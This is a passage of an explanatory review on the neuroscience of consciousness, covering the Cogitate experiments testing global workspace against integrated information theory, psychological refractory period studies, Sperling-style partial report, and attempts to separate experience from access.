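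A threshold can rise for at least two reasons. Suppose a target provides evidence that averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and a person says "seen" whenever the evidence exceeds 1. The person then reports half of the targets. If brain damage reduces the average evidence to 0.5, the person reports 31% of them. The person also reports 31% if the damage does not change the evidence but makes them more cautious, so that they say "seen" only when it exceeds 1.5. In both cases, the target must be stronger for the person to report it half the time.

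Patients' accuracy at identifying the target helps to distinguish weaker visual evidence from greater caution in reporting, because only weaker evidence should reduce it. Their identification suffered less than their reports of seeing the target, so the damage probably affected their judgement of visibility as well as, or more than, the visual evidence. But this doesn't show whether patients had fainter experiences or only became less willing or able to report what they saw.

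Even if the damage did weaken experience, prefrontal cortex might only have been a prerequisite for it. Damage to the eye also raises visual thresholds, but this doesn't show that experience occurs in the eye. Del Cul and colleagues favoured a similar supporting role for prefrontal cortex, in which feedback amplifies activity in visual areas, but in their theory the amplifying loop is also part of conscious access.

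The patients still saw targets when the delay was long enough, so the damaged areas were not necessary for all conscious vision. This is only weak evidence against a prefrontal role, because a workspace spread over many areas could survive the loss of one part, and the undamaged hemisphere may have compensated. The result also fits RPT, since damage that impaired only access would make people report fewer targets without changing their experience.

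## The first Cogitate experiment on long-lasting images

Researchers use masks, rivalry and faint sounds to study what happens in the brain when a percept appears or changes. People also go on seeing a picture that stays in front of them, and theories of consciousness disagree about what the brain must do during that time. The Cogitate Consortium designed its first experiment around this disagreement. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

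The experiment tested GNWT against IIT. IIT holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters expect the network with the most phi to lie mainly in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex. Phi is very hard to test directly, so both camps committed to predictions about where and when brain activity should occur.

### Pictures that stay in view

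Participants saw faces, objects, letters and false fonts (meaningless shapes that resemble letters), one at a time. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. Before each block, the experimenters showed participants two targets, either a face and an object or a letter and a false font, and participants pressed a button whenever a target appeared. When the targets were a face and an object, all other faces and objects were relevant, because participants had to check them against the targets, while letters and false fonts were irrelevant. The reverse was true when the targets were a letter and a false font. Orientation and duration were irrelevant in every block.

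The consortium tested 120 people with fMRI, 102 with MEG and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. After exclusions, the researchers used about a third of the fMRI and MEG recordings to refine their methods, which left 73 people for the main fMRI analyses and 65 for the main MEG analyses. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* notes that each method had its own participants. Researchers therefore cannot compare the three kinds of signal within one person.

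Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. Everyone had agreed beforehand which results would count against each theory.

| Test | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding of content | Best at the back of the brain, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal cortex | Possible from prefrontal cortex | Category in both places, orientation clearly only at the back |
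| Duration of activity | Activity at the back lasts as long as the experience | Prefrontal bursts 0.3 to 0.5 s after onset and after offset | Some lasting activity at the back, prefrontal bursts almost only at onset |
| Connectivity | Lasting synchrony between face or object areas and early visual cortex | Brief synchrony between face or object areas and prefrontal cortex | Neither, using the planned measure |

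### What prefrontal cortex held

Ferrante and colleagues tested whether prefrontal cortex represents pictures regardless of the task. They trained a decoder to tell faces from objects on trials where the pictures were irrelevant to the task, then tested it on trials where they were relevant. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With intracranial recordings, the decoder was right more than 95% of the time at the back of the brain and about 70% of the time in prefrontal cortex. It worked for roughly as long as the picture lasted at the back of the brain, but only from about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared in prefrontal cortex, even if the picture stayed for 1.5 seconds.

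Decoders identified which way a face was turned with about 95% accuracy using signals from the back of the brain, averaged over several trials (guessing would give 33%). The researchers found no information about orientation in prefrontal cortex with intracranial recordings or fMRI. Prefrontal decoding with MEG was 35% accurate, which may have been due to signal leaking from the back of the head. They also found no prefrontal information about the identity of individual pictures.

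Dehaene finds this unsurprising, because these recordings are much coarser than the ones that showed what individual prefrontal neurons represent in monkeys. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further planned tests of both theories in monkeys and mice.

A sceptic about prefrontal cortex has a different explanation, based on what the task required. Prefrontal cortex hardly seemed to represent orientation, the one feature that was certainly irrelevant to the task. Category may have mattered even on "irrelevant" trials, because a person looking for a letter has to recognise that a face is not a letter before dismissing it. Ferrante and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out some remaining task relevance for category.

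Adding prefrontal signals to posterior ones never made decoding more accurate. IIT's supporters had predicted this, but the result is also compatible with GNWT, because in that theory prefrontal neurons pass information on and need not add any.

### Synchrony between areas

For the connectivity test, the researchers had planned to measure whether the rhythms of two areas keep a constant relation. On each trial, one area's rhythm leads the other's by some angle θ. The measure compares this angle across every pair of trials, j and k:

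consistency = average of cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

The result is 1 if the angle is the same on every trial and close to 0 if it varies at random. Two areas can score highly without communicating if the picture sets off a response in both at a fixed time. Most of the synchrony that Ferrante and colleagues found was of this kind. It was also brief and at low frequencies, so it matched neither theory's prediction.

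They then removed the average response to the picture and checked whether activity in two areas strengthened and weakened together, a measure they had not planned to rely on. On this measure, prefrontal cortex was briefly linked with both face and object areas, at about the time GNWT predicted. Early visual cortex was linked with object areas, but this link was also brief, contrary to IIT's prediction. The intracranial comparison is uneven, though, because there were 472 electrodes in prefrontal cortex and only 12 in early visual cortex.

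The consortium considers the lack of lasting synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT, because the theory identifies consciousness with the state of a connected network. GNWT's most serious problem came from the duration test.

### The missing response at offset

According to GNWT, a burst of prefrontal activity must occur when a picture enters the workspace. The experience can continue after this activity dies down, while the brain stores the content without sustained firing, for example in temporary changes to the connections between neurons. When the picture disappears, a second burst should update the workspace.

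Of the 655 electrodes in prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when a picture appeared. None showed the predicted pair of responses, one at onset and one at offset. An exploratory analysis found one electrode that responded to both events, but at 0.15 seconds, earlier than the theory predicts. The method did find such pairs at ten electrodes in visual cortex. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) agrees with the consortium that insensitive measurement cannot explain the missing response.

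At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. This small share was enough for IIT to pass. Only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces stayed active that long, and most of the others responded briefly when the picture appeared. Information about the orientation of faces also faded after about half a second. The face stayed in view and presumably kept looking as if it was turned to one side, so anyone who expects a signal to last as long as the experience has to explain why this information faded.

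Dehaene replies that people may have attended to each picture only long enough to notice it and check whether it was a target. If their thoughts then wandered, they would not have been conscious of its disappearance, and no second burst would have been needed. People regularly miss things in plain view, including the interruptions caused by their own blinks. On this account, the brief prefrontal burst lasted about as long as the conscious experience.

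The protocol that Melloni and colleagues published in 2023 had already made the second burst conditional on the person consciously detecting the offset, so this explanation was not invented after the fact. Dehaene also says the burst was never a core prediction of the theory. But all parties had agreed that a missing burst would count against GNWT, and the experiment did not measure whether people noticed the offset. Ferrante and colleagues think the change from a picture to a blank screen was a clear change in experience, which the workspace should have registered somehow.

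The reply also changes the experience that GNWT has to explain. In the original prediction, people see the picture throughout, and silent storage fills the gap between two bursts. According to the reply, they may stop experiencing it well before it disappears, which conflicts with most people's impression of looking at a picture.

Dehaene suggests making the offset matter, for example by having an object pass behind a screen. Lepauvre (2025), in *Temporal Crossroads*, describes an earlier study that did find increased frontal and parietal activity at offset. But people in that study had to memorise the pictures, and every picture lasted 1.5 seconds, so the extra activity may reflect memory or the predictable timing. Any experiment that makes people attend to the offset will have a similar problem, because attention and task relevance can themselves produce frontal activity.

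### A tone that has to wait

Alex Lepauvre, Micha Engeser, Dehaene and Melloni looked for a way to tell how long a picture occupies the mind without asking people about it. Their 2026 preprint, *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*, uses the delay in people's responses to the second of two tasks that follow each other closely, which is called the psychological refractory period.

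In *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, Dehaene (2026) describes a 2008 experiment that traced the delay to a late stage of processing. Participants compared numbers and then judged the pitch of a tone. When the tasks overlapped, the early brain response to the tone still came at its usual time, but the P3 came much later. Dehaene concludes that both tasks need the workspace, which handles one content at a time.

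A simple model shows what the delay can reveal. Suppose that a tone needs a time A to reach the shared stage, that a picture leaves this stage at time E after its onset, and that deciding on the tone and answering takes a further time R. If the tone comes at time d after the picture, then:

response time = max(A, E − d) + R

If A is 200 ms, E is 320 ms and R is 400 ms, the response to a tone that starts together with the picture takes 720 ms. If the tone starts 466 ms later, the stage is free and the response takes 600 ms. The difference is only 120 ms, even though the picture doesn't leave the stage until 320 ms, because the tone takes 200 ms to reach the stage anyway.

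If a picture that lasts 1.5 seconds occupied the stage the whole time, playing the tone 466 ms later would shorten the response time by the full 466 ms. The experiment could therefore distinguish brief from lasting occupation.

The pictures and the visual task were the same as in the Cogitate experiment. Each trial also had a high or low tone, which played 0, 116, 232 or 466 ms after the picture either appeared or disappeared. Participants had to decide about the picture first and then press a button to report the tone's pitch. Twenty-one people took part, and 11 of them returned for a second experiment with extra questions. Lepauvre gives detailed results for pictures that were not targets. The table shows how much slower responses were at the shortest interval than at the longest.

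| Visual event | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant picture appears | 120 ms | 140 ms |
| Irrelevant picture appears | 110 ms | 150 ms |
| Picture disappears after 0.5 s | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| Picture disappears after 1.0 s | 20 ms | 60 ms |
| Picture disappears after 1.5 s | 40 ms | 50 ms |

The appearance of a picture delayed the response to the tone even when the picture was irrelevant, and the delay did not depend on how long the picture stayed. This fits the idea that a picture occupies the workspace only briefly, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that it does so until it disappears.

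Lepauvre and colleagues had predicted no delay when a picture disappeared, and that prediction failed. In the second experiment, the delay at the offset of the two longer pictures was more than a third of the delay at onset. Dehaene attributes the effect to expectation, since a disappearing picture could warn people that a tone was coming and so speed up their responses at longer intervals. Expectation can't be the whole explanation, because in the first experiment people responded 30 ms more slowly to a tone that coincided with the end of a 1.5-second picture than to a tone 466 ms after a picture appeared. The offset therefore seems to have slowed people down as well.

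People may have noticed the offset on only some trials. The tones may have made them more likely to notice it, because half the tones were timed to the offset. In the original experiment, which had no tones, people could have noticed the offset too rarely for a response to show up in the averages. GNWT's prediction could then still be correct, but nobody has yet recorded brain activity while using the tones to sort noticed offsets from missed ones.

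### Access, decision or experience

The delay measures how long one event keeps another from using a stage they share. Lepauvre and colleagues take this stage to be conscious access. However, people in their experiment had to decide whether to press the button every time a picture appeared, but had nothing to decide when it disappeared. If the shared stage is for making decisions, we would expect a large difference between onsets and offsets, whatever people were conscious of.

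The small delay at offset is evidence that an event can occupy the stage without any decision, and Lepauvre cites earlier work in which a stimulus with no task also delayed a later response. If so, the delay reflects more than decisions, but it still concerns information that the brain is actually processing. After the first few hundred milliseconds, a person looking at a face could still describe it if asked. Its content is still poised for use, so the person remains access-conscious of the face in Block's sense even after it has stopped delaying anything else.

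Lepauvre and colleagues also compared the delays with the Cogitate recordings. In parts of prefrontal cortex, decoders could tell faces from objects for longer when the pictures were relevant. Relevant pictures had also caused delays 10 ms longer in the first experiment, and Dehaene says that the recordings and the delays match even quantitatively. A difference that small is weak support for his claim, and in the second, smaller experiment the difference was not significant and went slightly the other way. Decoding also lasted longer for relevant pictures in the fusiform gyrus, at the back of the brain, so the match does not single out prefrontal cortex.

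In the second experiment, participants estimated after each trial how long they had taken to decide about the picture and the tone. Their responses to the tone slowed by 140 to 150 ms when it coincided with a non-target picture, but their estimates rose by only 30 to 40 ms. Earlier experiments had found no awareness of the delay. People even placed the second stimulus at or after the end of the first task, though it had arrived earlier. Dehaene infers that the second stimulus waits unconsciously until the workspace is free.

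But people can only estimate the timing of what they have accessed. If someone hears a tone immediately but gets access to it 150 ms later, their estimate may well start from the moment of access, and so match that of someone who doesn't hear the tone until then. Lepauvre acknowledges a similar gap for pictures, since the experiment can't test whether people keep experiencing a picture after their access to it has ended, even while they deal with the tone.

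A brief signal also doesn't imply a brief experience. A brain can represent that a picture lasted 1.5 seconds without firing for 1.5 seconds, for instance by registering when it began and when it ended. Lepauvre, Engeser and colleagues, in *How Does the Brain Sustain Visual Experiences?*, point out that the case against prefrontal cortex assumes that people's experience lasts as long as the picture is on the screen. Dehaene's reply in turn assumes that experience ends roughly when access does, which RPT's defenders reject. Mudrik and colleagues count the duration results as partial support for both kinds of theory, which fits their view that consciousness needs both sensory content and access to it.

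### No unseen pictures

Dehaene also objects to the design because every picture was easy to see, so the experiment had no unseen pictures to compare with the seen ones. Suppose a prefrontal electrode responds to a seen face with 10 units of activity. If it also responds to an unseen face with 10 units, the activity doesn't depend on awareness. If it responds to an unseen face with 2 units, most of the activity does depend on awareness. An experiment with only seen faces can't distinguish these cases, because it yields 10 units in both.

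Varying the duration doesn't solve this problem. It identifies activity that lasts as long as the picture, but neurons in visual cortex can respond selectively to a picture even under general anaesthesia. Dehaene therefore argues that any physiologist would have predicted the lasting activity at the back of the brain even without IIT, and that this activity is unconscious according to GNWT.

The same objection applies to Dehaene's view that the brief prefrontal activity confirms that irrelevant pictures ignite the workspace. The experiment had no unseen pictures for comparison, so that activity could equally be an unconscious signal passing through, or part of dismissing a picture that is not a target.

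Ferrante and colleagues answer that they were not looking for the NCC. They wanted to know whether the mechanisms in each theory are necessary for consciousness, and clearly visible pictures are ideal for this. If a theory requires a certain kind of activity whenever people see something, and people see a picture without that activity, this is evidence against the theory. The argument is sound, but it depends on knowing what people were conscious of. There is little doubt about this at the onset of a large picture in the middle of the screen, but the two sides dispute what people were conscious of at its offset.

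The second Cogitate experiment includes unseen pictures, but they fade within half a second, so it can't test how long activity lasts during a longer experience. That requires pictures that stay in view and that people sometimes miss. Hense and colleagues' 2024 study of faces hidden among lines came closer to meeting this requirement. The long-lasting VAN in that study is a difference between seen and unseen trials, so it is better evidence than the Cogitate recordings that activity at the back of the brain follows the experience and not just the picture. However, sustained attention could also explain it.

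## Attempts to find experience without access

To test whether one brain signal marks experience and another marks access, researchers could study a case in which a person has experience without access, or the reverse. In several experiments, researchers claim to have found experience without access, or at least to have held access steady while experience changed. Most of these experiments measured only behaviour, so at best they identify situations in which it would be worth recording brain activity.

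### Letters people see but can't name

People who glimpse an array of letters often say they saw more letters than they can name. The psychologist George Sperling investigated this in *The information available in brief visual presentations* (1960). With 12 letters in three rows, most people name only three or four, according to Emory University's *Iconic Memory*. Sperling therefore asked people to report only one row, which a high, medium or low tone indicated after the letters had disappeared. They could usually name about three of the row's four letters.

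Sperling compared this to a school examination, which tests only a sample of what a pupil knows. People could not predict which row the tone would pick, so they must have had about as much information on the other two rows:

letters available = share of the cued row reported × letters in the array = ¾ × 12 = 9

When the tone came later, the estimate fell, and after about 500 ms it was no higher than the number of letters people could name without a cue, according to a teaching page from Hanover College.

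In *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness* (2003), Rogier Landman, Lamme and a colleague reported a longer-lasting memory. People saw eight rectangles, then a grey screen for 1,600 ms, then the rectangles again. On half the trials, one rectangle had turned. People retained an estimated four or so rectangles without a cue, but six or seven if a cue during the grey interval pointed to the one that might change. The cue worked at any point in the interval. A cue after the interval didn't help, even though it also left people with only one rectangle to judge, so the earlier cue must have done more than simplify the decision.

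In *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, Ilja Sligte, Steven Scholte and Lamme compared cues given just after the first display, a second later, and after the second display had appeared. They inferred three memory stores. Iconic memory holds almost everything for a moment, and working memory holds a few items securely. A "fragile" store between them holds at least twice as much as working memory for about four seconds, or until a new display overwrites it.

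These capacities are estimates based on a simple model. Suppose that people store K of N items perfectly and guess about the rest. Let h be the proportion of real changes they report and f the proportion of unchanged trials on which they wrongly report a change. Guessing adds equally to both, so:

K = N × (h − f)

With eight rectangles, an h of 70% and an f of 20% gives a K of 4, while 90% and 5% gives 6.8. But people with a vague impression of all eight rectangles could produce the same percentages, so K cannot show whether people hold a few items in detail or many items roughly.

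Researchers also dispute whether the fragile store exists. *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice* notes that most accounts place the benefit of such cues within ordinary working memory. If those accounts are correct, the additional rectangles were already in the system that people use for reasoning and report, so they are poor examples of contents without access.

### Whether experience overflows access

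Block combined these results with participants' reports that they see all the rectangles. Their performance with the cue shows that their brains retain the orientation of nearly all of them, but working memory holds only about four. Block argues that the best explanation is that people experience the specific orientation of nearly every rectangle but have access to only about half, so experience overflows access.

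Each rectangle is accessible, because people could have reported it if the cue had pointed to it, but they cannot access all eight at once. The argument therefore concerns only experience without actual access, a limit that Block accepts.

Kouider and colleagues answered in 2010 that people experience the display only partially. On their view, people see that there are letters everywhere, and perhaps some fragments, but do not experience each letter's specific shape. The brain stores the shapes unconsciously until a cue brings some of them into experience. Both sides can accept that the brain stores the details, so better estimates of capacity won't settle the dispute.

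In 2009, Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Kouider found some evidence for this reply. When they put altered letters into arrays like Sperling's, people often believed they had seen only real letters. An impression of having seen every letter can therefore be partly wrong. But people can misremember or misjudge a detailed experience, so the illusion doesn't show that the original experience was vague.

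Zohar Bronfman and colleagues tried to avoid relying on such impressions. In their 2014 experiment, people memorised letters from one row and judged whether the colours in the other rows were similar or varied. They judged the colours better than chance without remembering fewer letters. Bronfman and colleagues took this to mean that people experienced the individual colours without using up working memory. Emily Ward and colleagues replied in 2016 that people could judge the variety of colours even when they failed to notice that individual colours had changed. People may therefore need only a general impression of variety to make the judgement, and they have access to that impression, since they can report it.

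Mudrik and colleagues suggest another reading of Sperling's experiments, in which people insist that they saw a whole array of letters but name only a few. Both the insistence and the naming are reports, and neither takes precedence over the other. Naming letters also requires memory and language, so people may have access to more than they can name. On this reading, experience overflows what people can report but not what they can access.

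### A cue that comes after the stimulus

Sperling's tone may have created some of the detail that it seemed to reveal, if a cue can change what people experience even after the stimulus has gone. In 2013, Sergent and colleagues tested for this effect by drawing attention to the location of a single faint striped patch 100 to 400 ms after it had appeared. The late cue made people better at detecting the patch and judging its orientation, and made them rate it as more visible.

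Using one patch improved on crowded displays, where a cue may only tell people which item to keep in memory. Sergent and colleagues concluded that the cue made people consciously see patches they would otherwise have missed. If the tone in Sperling's experiment had a similar effect, it brought the cued row into clear experience, and people need not have experienced the other rows in the same detail.

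A defender of RPT can reply that people experienced the faint patch from the start and that the cue gave them access to it, which let them rate how visible it had been. The visibility ratings can't decide between these accounts, because people can only rate what they have accessed. It is also uncertain how far a result with a patch at the threshold of visibility applies to letters that are easy to see.

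EEG recordings could help test whether the cue creates the experience. If it does, a signal of experience such as the VAN should appear only after the cue. A VAN before the cue would be harder to interpret, since it could mark either an experience or an unconscious trace strong enough for the cue to make conscious.

In 2011 Sligte and colleagues reported that magnetic stimulation of prefrontal cortex impaired working memory but not the fragile store. *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation of the Right Superior Parietal Lobule Modulates the Retro-Cue* reports that stimulating upper parietal cortex altered the benefit of a late cue. The first result supports a store separate from working memory, and the second suggests that using its contents involves parietal areas that GNWT includes in the workspace. Neither result indicates whether people experience the uncued items, or links those items to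 the VAN, the P3b or ignition.

### A noise people notice when it stops

People sometimes notice the hum of a refrigerator only when it stops, and feel that they had been hearing it all along. In *Experiencing without knowing?*, Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) based an experiment on this experience. While the noise was still playing, participants had to say whether they heard anything, which the person in Block's example of the drill does not have to do.

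Each of the 48 trials began with a tone and two everyday sounds, such as a barking dog and a ringing phone. Two thirds of the trials also included a quiet hiss, chosen from six versions with different upper frequencies. As the other sounds stopped one by one, participants answered questions about what they could hear. Once only the hiss remained, the experimenters asked "Do you hear something?" They then switched it off and asked whether anything had changed. Finally, participants heard two versions of the hiss and chose the one that had been playing.

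Amir and colleagues were interested in trials on which participants said they heard nothing but then noticed the hiss stop, which they called P-trials, for phenomenal consciousness. These made up 12.3% of the trials with a hiss across all 103 people tested. The main analysis included only the 40 participants who had at least four P-trials. The table shows their results, with accuracy calculated from the paper's reported odds.

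| Said they heard something | Noticed it stop | Share of trials with a hiss | Accuracy at choosing the hiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 57% | 82% |
| No (P-trials) | Yes | 24% | 71% |
| No | No | 19% | 54%, not significantly above chance |

The last row's accuracy comes from only 20 participants, because the others had too few such trials. On trials where people denied hearing the hiss, they did better if they noticed it stop. Amir and colleagues argue that unconscious processing should have been the same either way, since the sound was the same, and that the difference therefore reflects an experience people had without access to it at the time.

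The statistical evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.048). Even if the same sound reaches the ear on every trial, the hiss could leave a stronger unconscious trace in the brain on some trials than on others. A stronger trace would make it easier to notice when the hiss ends and to recognise its pitch. P-trials would then show better accuracy even if nobody had experienced the hiss before it stopped.

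People might also have worked out how the hiss had sounded from its last moments. To test this, Amir and colleagues played 40 other people a one-second tone followed by only 30, 40 or 50 ms of hiss. Even when these people said they had heard the hiss, their accuracy was about 53% at the two shorter durations and 58% at the longest, well below that on P-trials, so a brief fragment was not enough. But on P-trials the hiss had played for much longer, and people could have drawn on a longer memory of it. Amir and colleagues recognise that noticing the end of a long, familiar sound may differ from hearing a short one.

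The blog post *Experiencing without knowing?* (2023) suggests that the hiss was preconscious in Dehaene's sense, held in short-term memory until its sudden end drew attention to that memory. Amir and colleagues reject a simple explanation based on memory for unattended sounds, because their participants were trying to hear the hiss when they denied hearing it. They also say that the end of the hiss made people realise they had heard it before, whereas the late cue in Sergent and colleagues' experiment made the stimulus seem to occur at the moment of the cue. However, a sound stored unconsciously could also seem past once it becomes conscious, since people know it has stopped.

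It is also possible that people had weak access to the hiss all along. A person might hear a faint background hiss and still answer no, because it hardly seems to count as "something". The order of the trials supports this explanation. At the start of the experiment, but not later, P-trials outnumbered trials on which people reported hearing the hiss, and they became less common as people gained experience. People were also slightly less confident on P-trials (3.9 out of 5) than when they said they heard the hiss (4.2).

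Mudrik, who led the experiment, has since co-written the paper that treats access as a condition of all consciousness. Mudrik and colleagues now describe a state like the one on P-trials as unconscious processing that can become conscious in retrospect. The later paper changes the criterion for counting a state as conscious, but doesn't dispute that people noticed the hiss stop or recognised it afterwards.

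Amir and colleagues recorded no brain activity. They suggest comparing P-trials with trials on which people missed the hiss altogether, but their design produced too few of either for EEG. Even the 40 selected participants averaged only about eight P-trials and six complete misses each. With 10 microvolts of noise per trial, each person's difference between the two averages would have about 5 microvolts of noise, which is larger than most reported VANs.

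Timing is also a problem. The VAN and its counterpart in hearing follow the start of a stimulus, and here the hiss began among louder sounds, many seconds before the critical question. Aligning the recording to the end of the hiss would be easier, but people are conscious of that change and have access to it, so a signal of noticing the end could be mistaken for a signal of having heard the hiss.

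### Equal accuracy, different reports of seeing

People are usually better at identifying a stimulus when they say they see it, so a brain area whose activity differs between seen and unseen trials may reflect their success at the task. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham looked for two conditions with equal success but different reports. They called this combination relative blindsight, after blindsight patients, who can guess correctly about things they say they don't see.

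Participants saw a square or a diamond, followed by a mask whose inner edge surrounded where the shape had been. This kind of mask works best at intermediate delays, so two different delays can produce the same accuracy. At 33 and 100 ms, participants identified the shape about equally well, but at 33 ms they more often said they had guessed.

fMRI showed more activity at the longer delay in only one area, the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe. Parietal activity did not differ even by a lenient standard, according to the excerpts from the study in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006). When the researchers instead compared correct with incorrect trials, they found differences across prefrontal, premotor, parietal and temporal areas. Some of the widespread activity that other experiments had linked to consciousness may therefore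 reflect good performance.

This experiment separates accuracy from reported visibility, which is useful for judging other experiments, but it doesn't separate experience from access. A correct guess doesn't show access in Block's sense, and saying "seen" is itself a report. At the longer delay, people may have had a clearer experience, better access to the shape, or both.

Equal accuracy doesn't mean that the visual signals were equally strong. Suppose the evidence for the correct and wrong shapes averages 2 units and 1 unit at one delay, and 4 and 3 at the other. If each has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, people choose correctly 76% of the time at both delays, because accuracy depends only on the difference between the two averages. But if they say "seen" whenever the stronger evidence exceeds 3 units, they will say it much more often at the second delay.

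*Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking* (Jannati and Di Lollo, 2012) proposes a more specific explanation. At short delays, the shape and the mask merge into one image in which four small black triangles remain visible. People can infer the shape from the triangles' positions without seeing it clearly. At longer delays, they see the shape itself. They may therefore say "guessed" at short delays because they are describing a different kind of evidence.

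Jannati and Di Lollo first reproduced the original result with 30 people. They then asked 22 others to find a missing dot, a task in which merging the images gave no extra clue. Within each of two pairs of delays, accuracy was equal and people said "seen" about equally often. Another 11 participants were told to press "seen" if they "think" they saw the target, rather than if they "actually" saw it. This change increased the number of "seen" answers without affecting accuracy.

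Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, also reproduced the effect, then removed it by using measures that do not depend on how willing people are to say "seen". The replication catalogue FORRT, in its entry for *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, lists a 2016 experiment by Brian Maniscalco and Lau as a successful replication. These results are compatible because the critics accept that people give different reports at the two delays, but dispute whether those reports reflect different experiences.

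The same problem affects the search for the reverse case, in which people use information they do not experience. Amerio, Peters and Cleeremans (2024) tested whether people could tell which way two lines were offset when they could not see the offset. The experimenters hid the lines with a mask or showed them for only 1 to 3 ms, and measured visibility in a way that response bias could not affect. They found some signs of perception without awareness but no conclusive evidence.

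Lau and Passingham's fMRI measure does not match any of the proposed signals. fMRI cannot show whether the prefrontal difference occurred at the time of the VAN or the P3b, and the extra activity was in a single area, whereas ignition requires a widespread change. The area may also have helped people judge how clear the shape was, as later work on patients with prefrontal damage suggests.

### Equal performance with EEG

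The philosopher Vitor Pereira used EEG to separate phenomenal from access consciousness in *Occipital and left temporal EEG correlates of phenomenal consciousness* (2015). One group of eight people saw a square or diamond for 17 ms, followed by an equally brief mask, and had to identify the mask. Another group of nine saw the shape between two masks of 167 ms each and had to identify the shape. Both groups later identified unmasked squares and diamonds.

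Both groups identified about 97 to 98% of these unmasked shapes, but the second group rated them as more visible. It also had a larger positive wave from 300 to 800 ms over the back of the head. Pereira argued that access was the same in both groups, so the difference in ratings and brain activity must reflect phenomenal consciousness.

The experiment is too weak to support this conclusion. Small groups can differ in their brain responses and in how they use a rating scale, regardless of what they experience. An unmasked shape may also seem clearer after a series of heavily masked ones. And when almost everyone answers correctly, accuracy can't reveal moderate differences in access. Pereira's analysis of the ratings treated more than 2,000 answers from 17 people as independent, which makes a difference between the groups look more certain than it is.

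The brain results were also inconsistent. Over the left temporal lobe, the wave was larger in the second group for diamonds but smaller for squares. It overlapped the P3b in time and came later than the VAN usually does, the opposite of what one would expect if early activity marks experience. Pereira used only three electrodes, none of them over the middle of the parietal scalp, and so could not establish whether the wave was a P3b. Pereira later divided the same recordings into components of different frequencies, but the limits of the original groups and tasks remained.

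*Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* (Noorman, Stein and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison of early and late activity. Thirty people looked for an illusory triangle, which appears when notched black discs line up. The experimenters made the triangle hard to see by either masking it or presenting it during the attentional blink. They adjusted the mask so that people detected the triangle equally well in both conditions. People were also equally good at judging whether their answers were correct.

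A decoder used brain activity at 200 to 250 ms, mainly at the back of the head, to distinguish displays with the triangle from displays without it. It was more accurate during the attentional blink than with the mask. At 375 to 475 ms, the range of the P3b, its accuracy was similar in both conditions and closely followed people's performance. The early period overlaps the VAN, but the VAN is the voltage difference between seen and unseen trials, not a measure of how well a decoder identifies a triangle.

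A supporter of RPT could say that the early activity reflects experiences that people failed to access during the attentional blink. Noorman and colleagues make the narrower claim that feedback within visual areas survives inattention better than it survives a mask. They analysed all the trials together, including those on which people detected the triangle, so the additional early activity did not come only from missed triangles. As Amir and colleagues point out about earlier experiments with illusory shapes, such activity shows unaccessed experience only if the brain cannot combine the parts of a shape unconsciously.

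The late activity is equally hard to attribute to access itself, because people had to report the triangle on every trial and the decoder may have picked up their decision or their memory of the answer. Repeating the comparison without a report would show whether the late similarity remains, but researchers would then need another way to match what people perceive in the two conditions.

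## Why the comparisons may isolate neither kind of consciousness

Like every other design in this field, Noorman and colleagues' experiment controls some differences between seen and unseen trials and leaves others in place. The table compares the main experiments. A signal "survived" if it still accompanied perception when people had no task involving the stimulus or did not have to report it.

| Experiment | Stimulus | Awareness | Task relevance | Report | Outcome |
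|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked digits | Mask delay varied | Varied | Always relevant | Every trial | P3b followed reports, with no test of whether it survives |
| Imagined tones | Silence throughout | Varied | Always relevant | Every trial | Early negativity, no late positivity |
| Masked drawings | Mask timing varied | Varied | Varied | Varied | P3b vanished |
| Masked squares and red lines | Duration varied | Varied | Varied | None for these stimuli | VAN survived, P3b mostly vanished |
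| Faces with five mask delays | Mask delay varied | Varied | Varied | Varied | fcN2 followed visibility without report, P3b vanished |
| Hidden squares | Same | Varied | Varied | After each phase | Wave like the VAN survived, P3b vanished |
| Pictures behind a video game | Same | Varied | Secondary task | One third of trials | VAN and fcN2 survived, P3b came only after a question |
| Faint vowels | Loudness varied | Varied | Varied | Varied | Late split survived, P300 vanished |
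| Rivalry in people | Same | Content switched | Varied | Varied | Visual and parietal activity survived, frontal activity mostly vanished |
| Rivalry in monkeys | Same | Content switched | No task | None | Prefrontal neurons followed the percept |
| Long-lasting pictures | Duration varied | Always seen | Varied | Targets only | Brief prefrontal activity at onset survived |

None of these experiments changed experience while keeping access the same, or the reverse. When people became aware of something, they could also have said so if asked. When the monkeys became aware of something, they could presumably have acted on it.

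Each way of making people miss a stimulus on some trials also has a drawback. Weakening or masking the stimulus changes what reaches the eye or ear. Distracting people keeps the stimulus the same but changes their attention, and Bola and Doradzińska (2021) question whether the early negativity reflects awareness or attention. Experimenters can also show the same faint stimulus every time, so that people see it on some trials and miss it on others by chance, but they then have to sort the trials using reports or a substitute such as a classifier.

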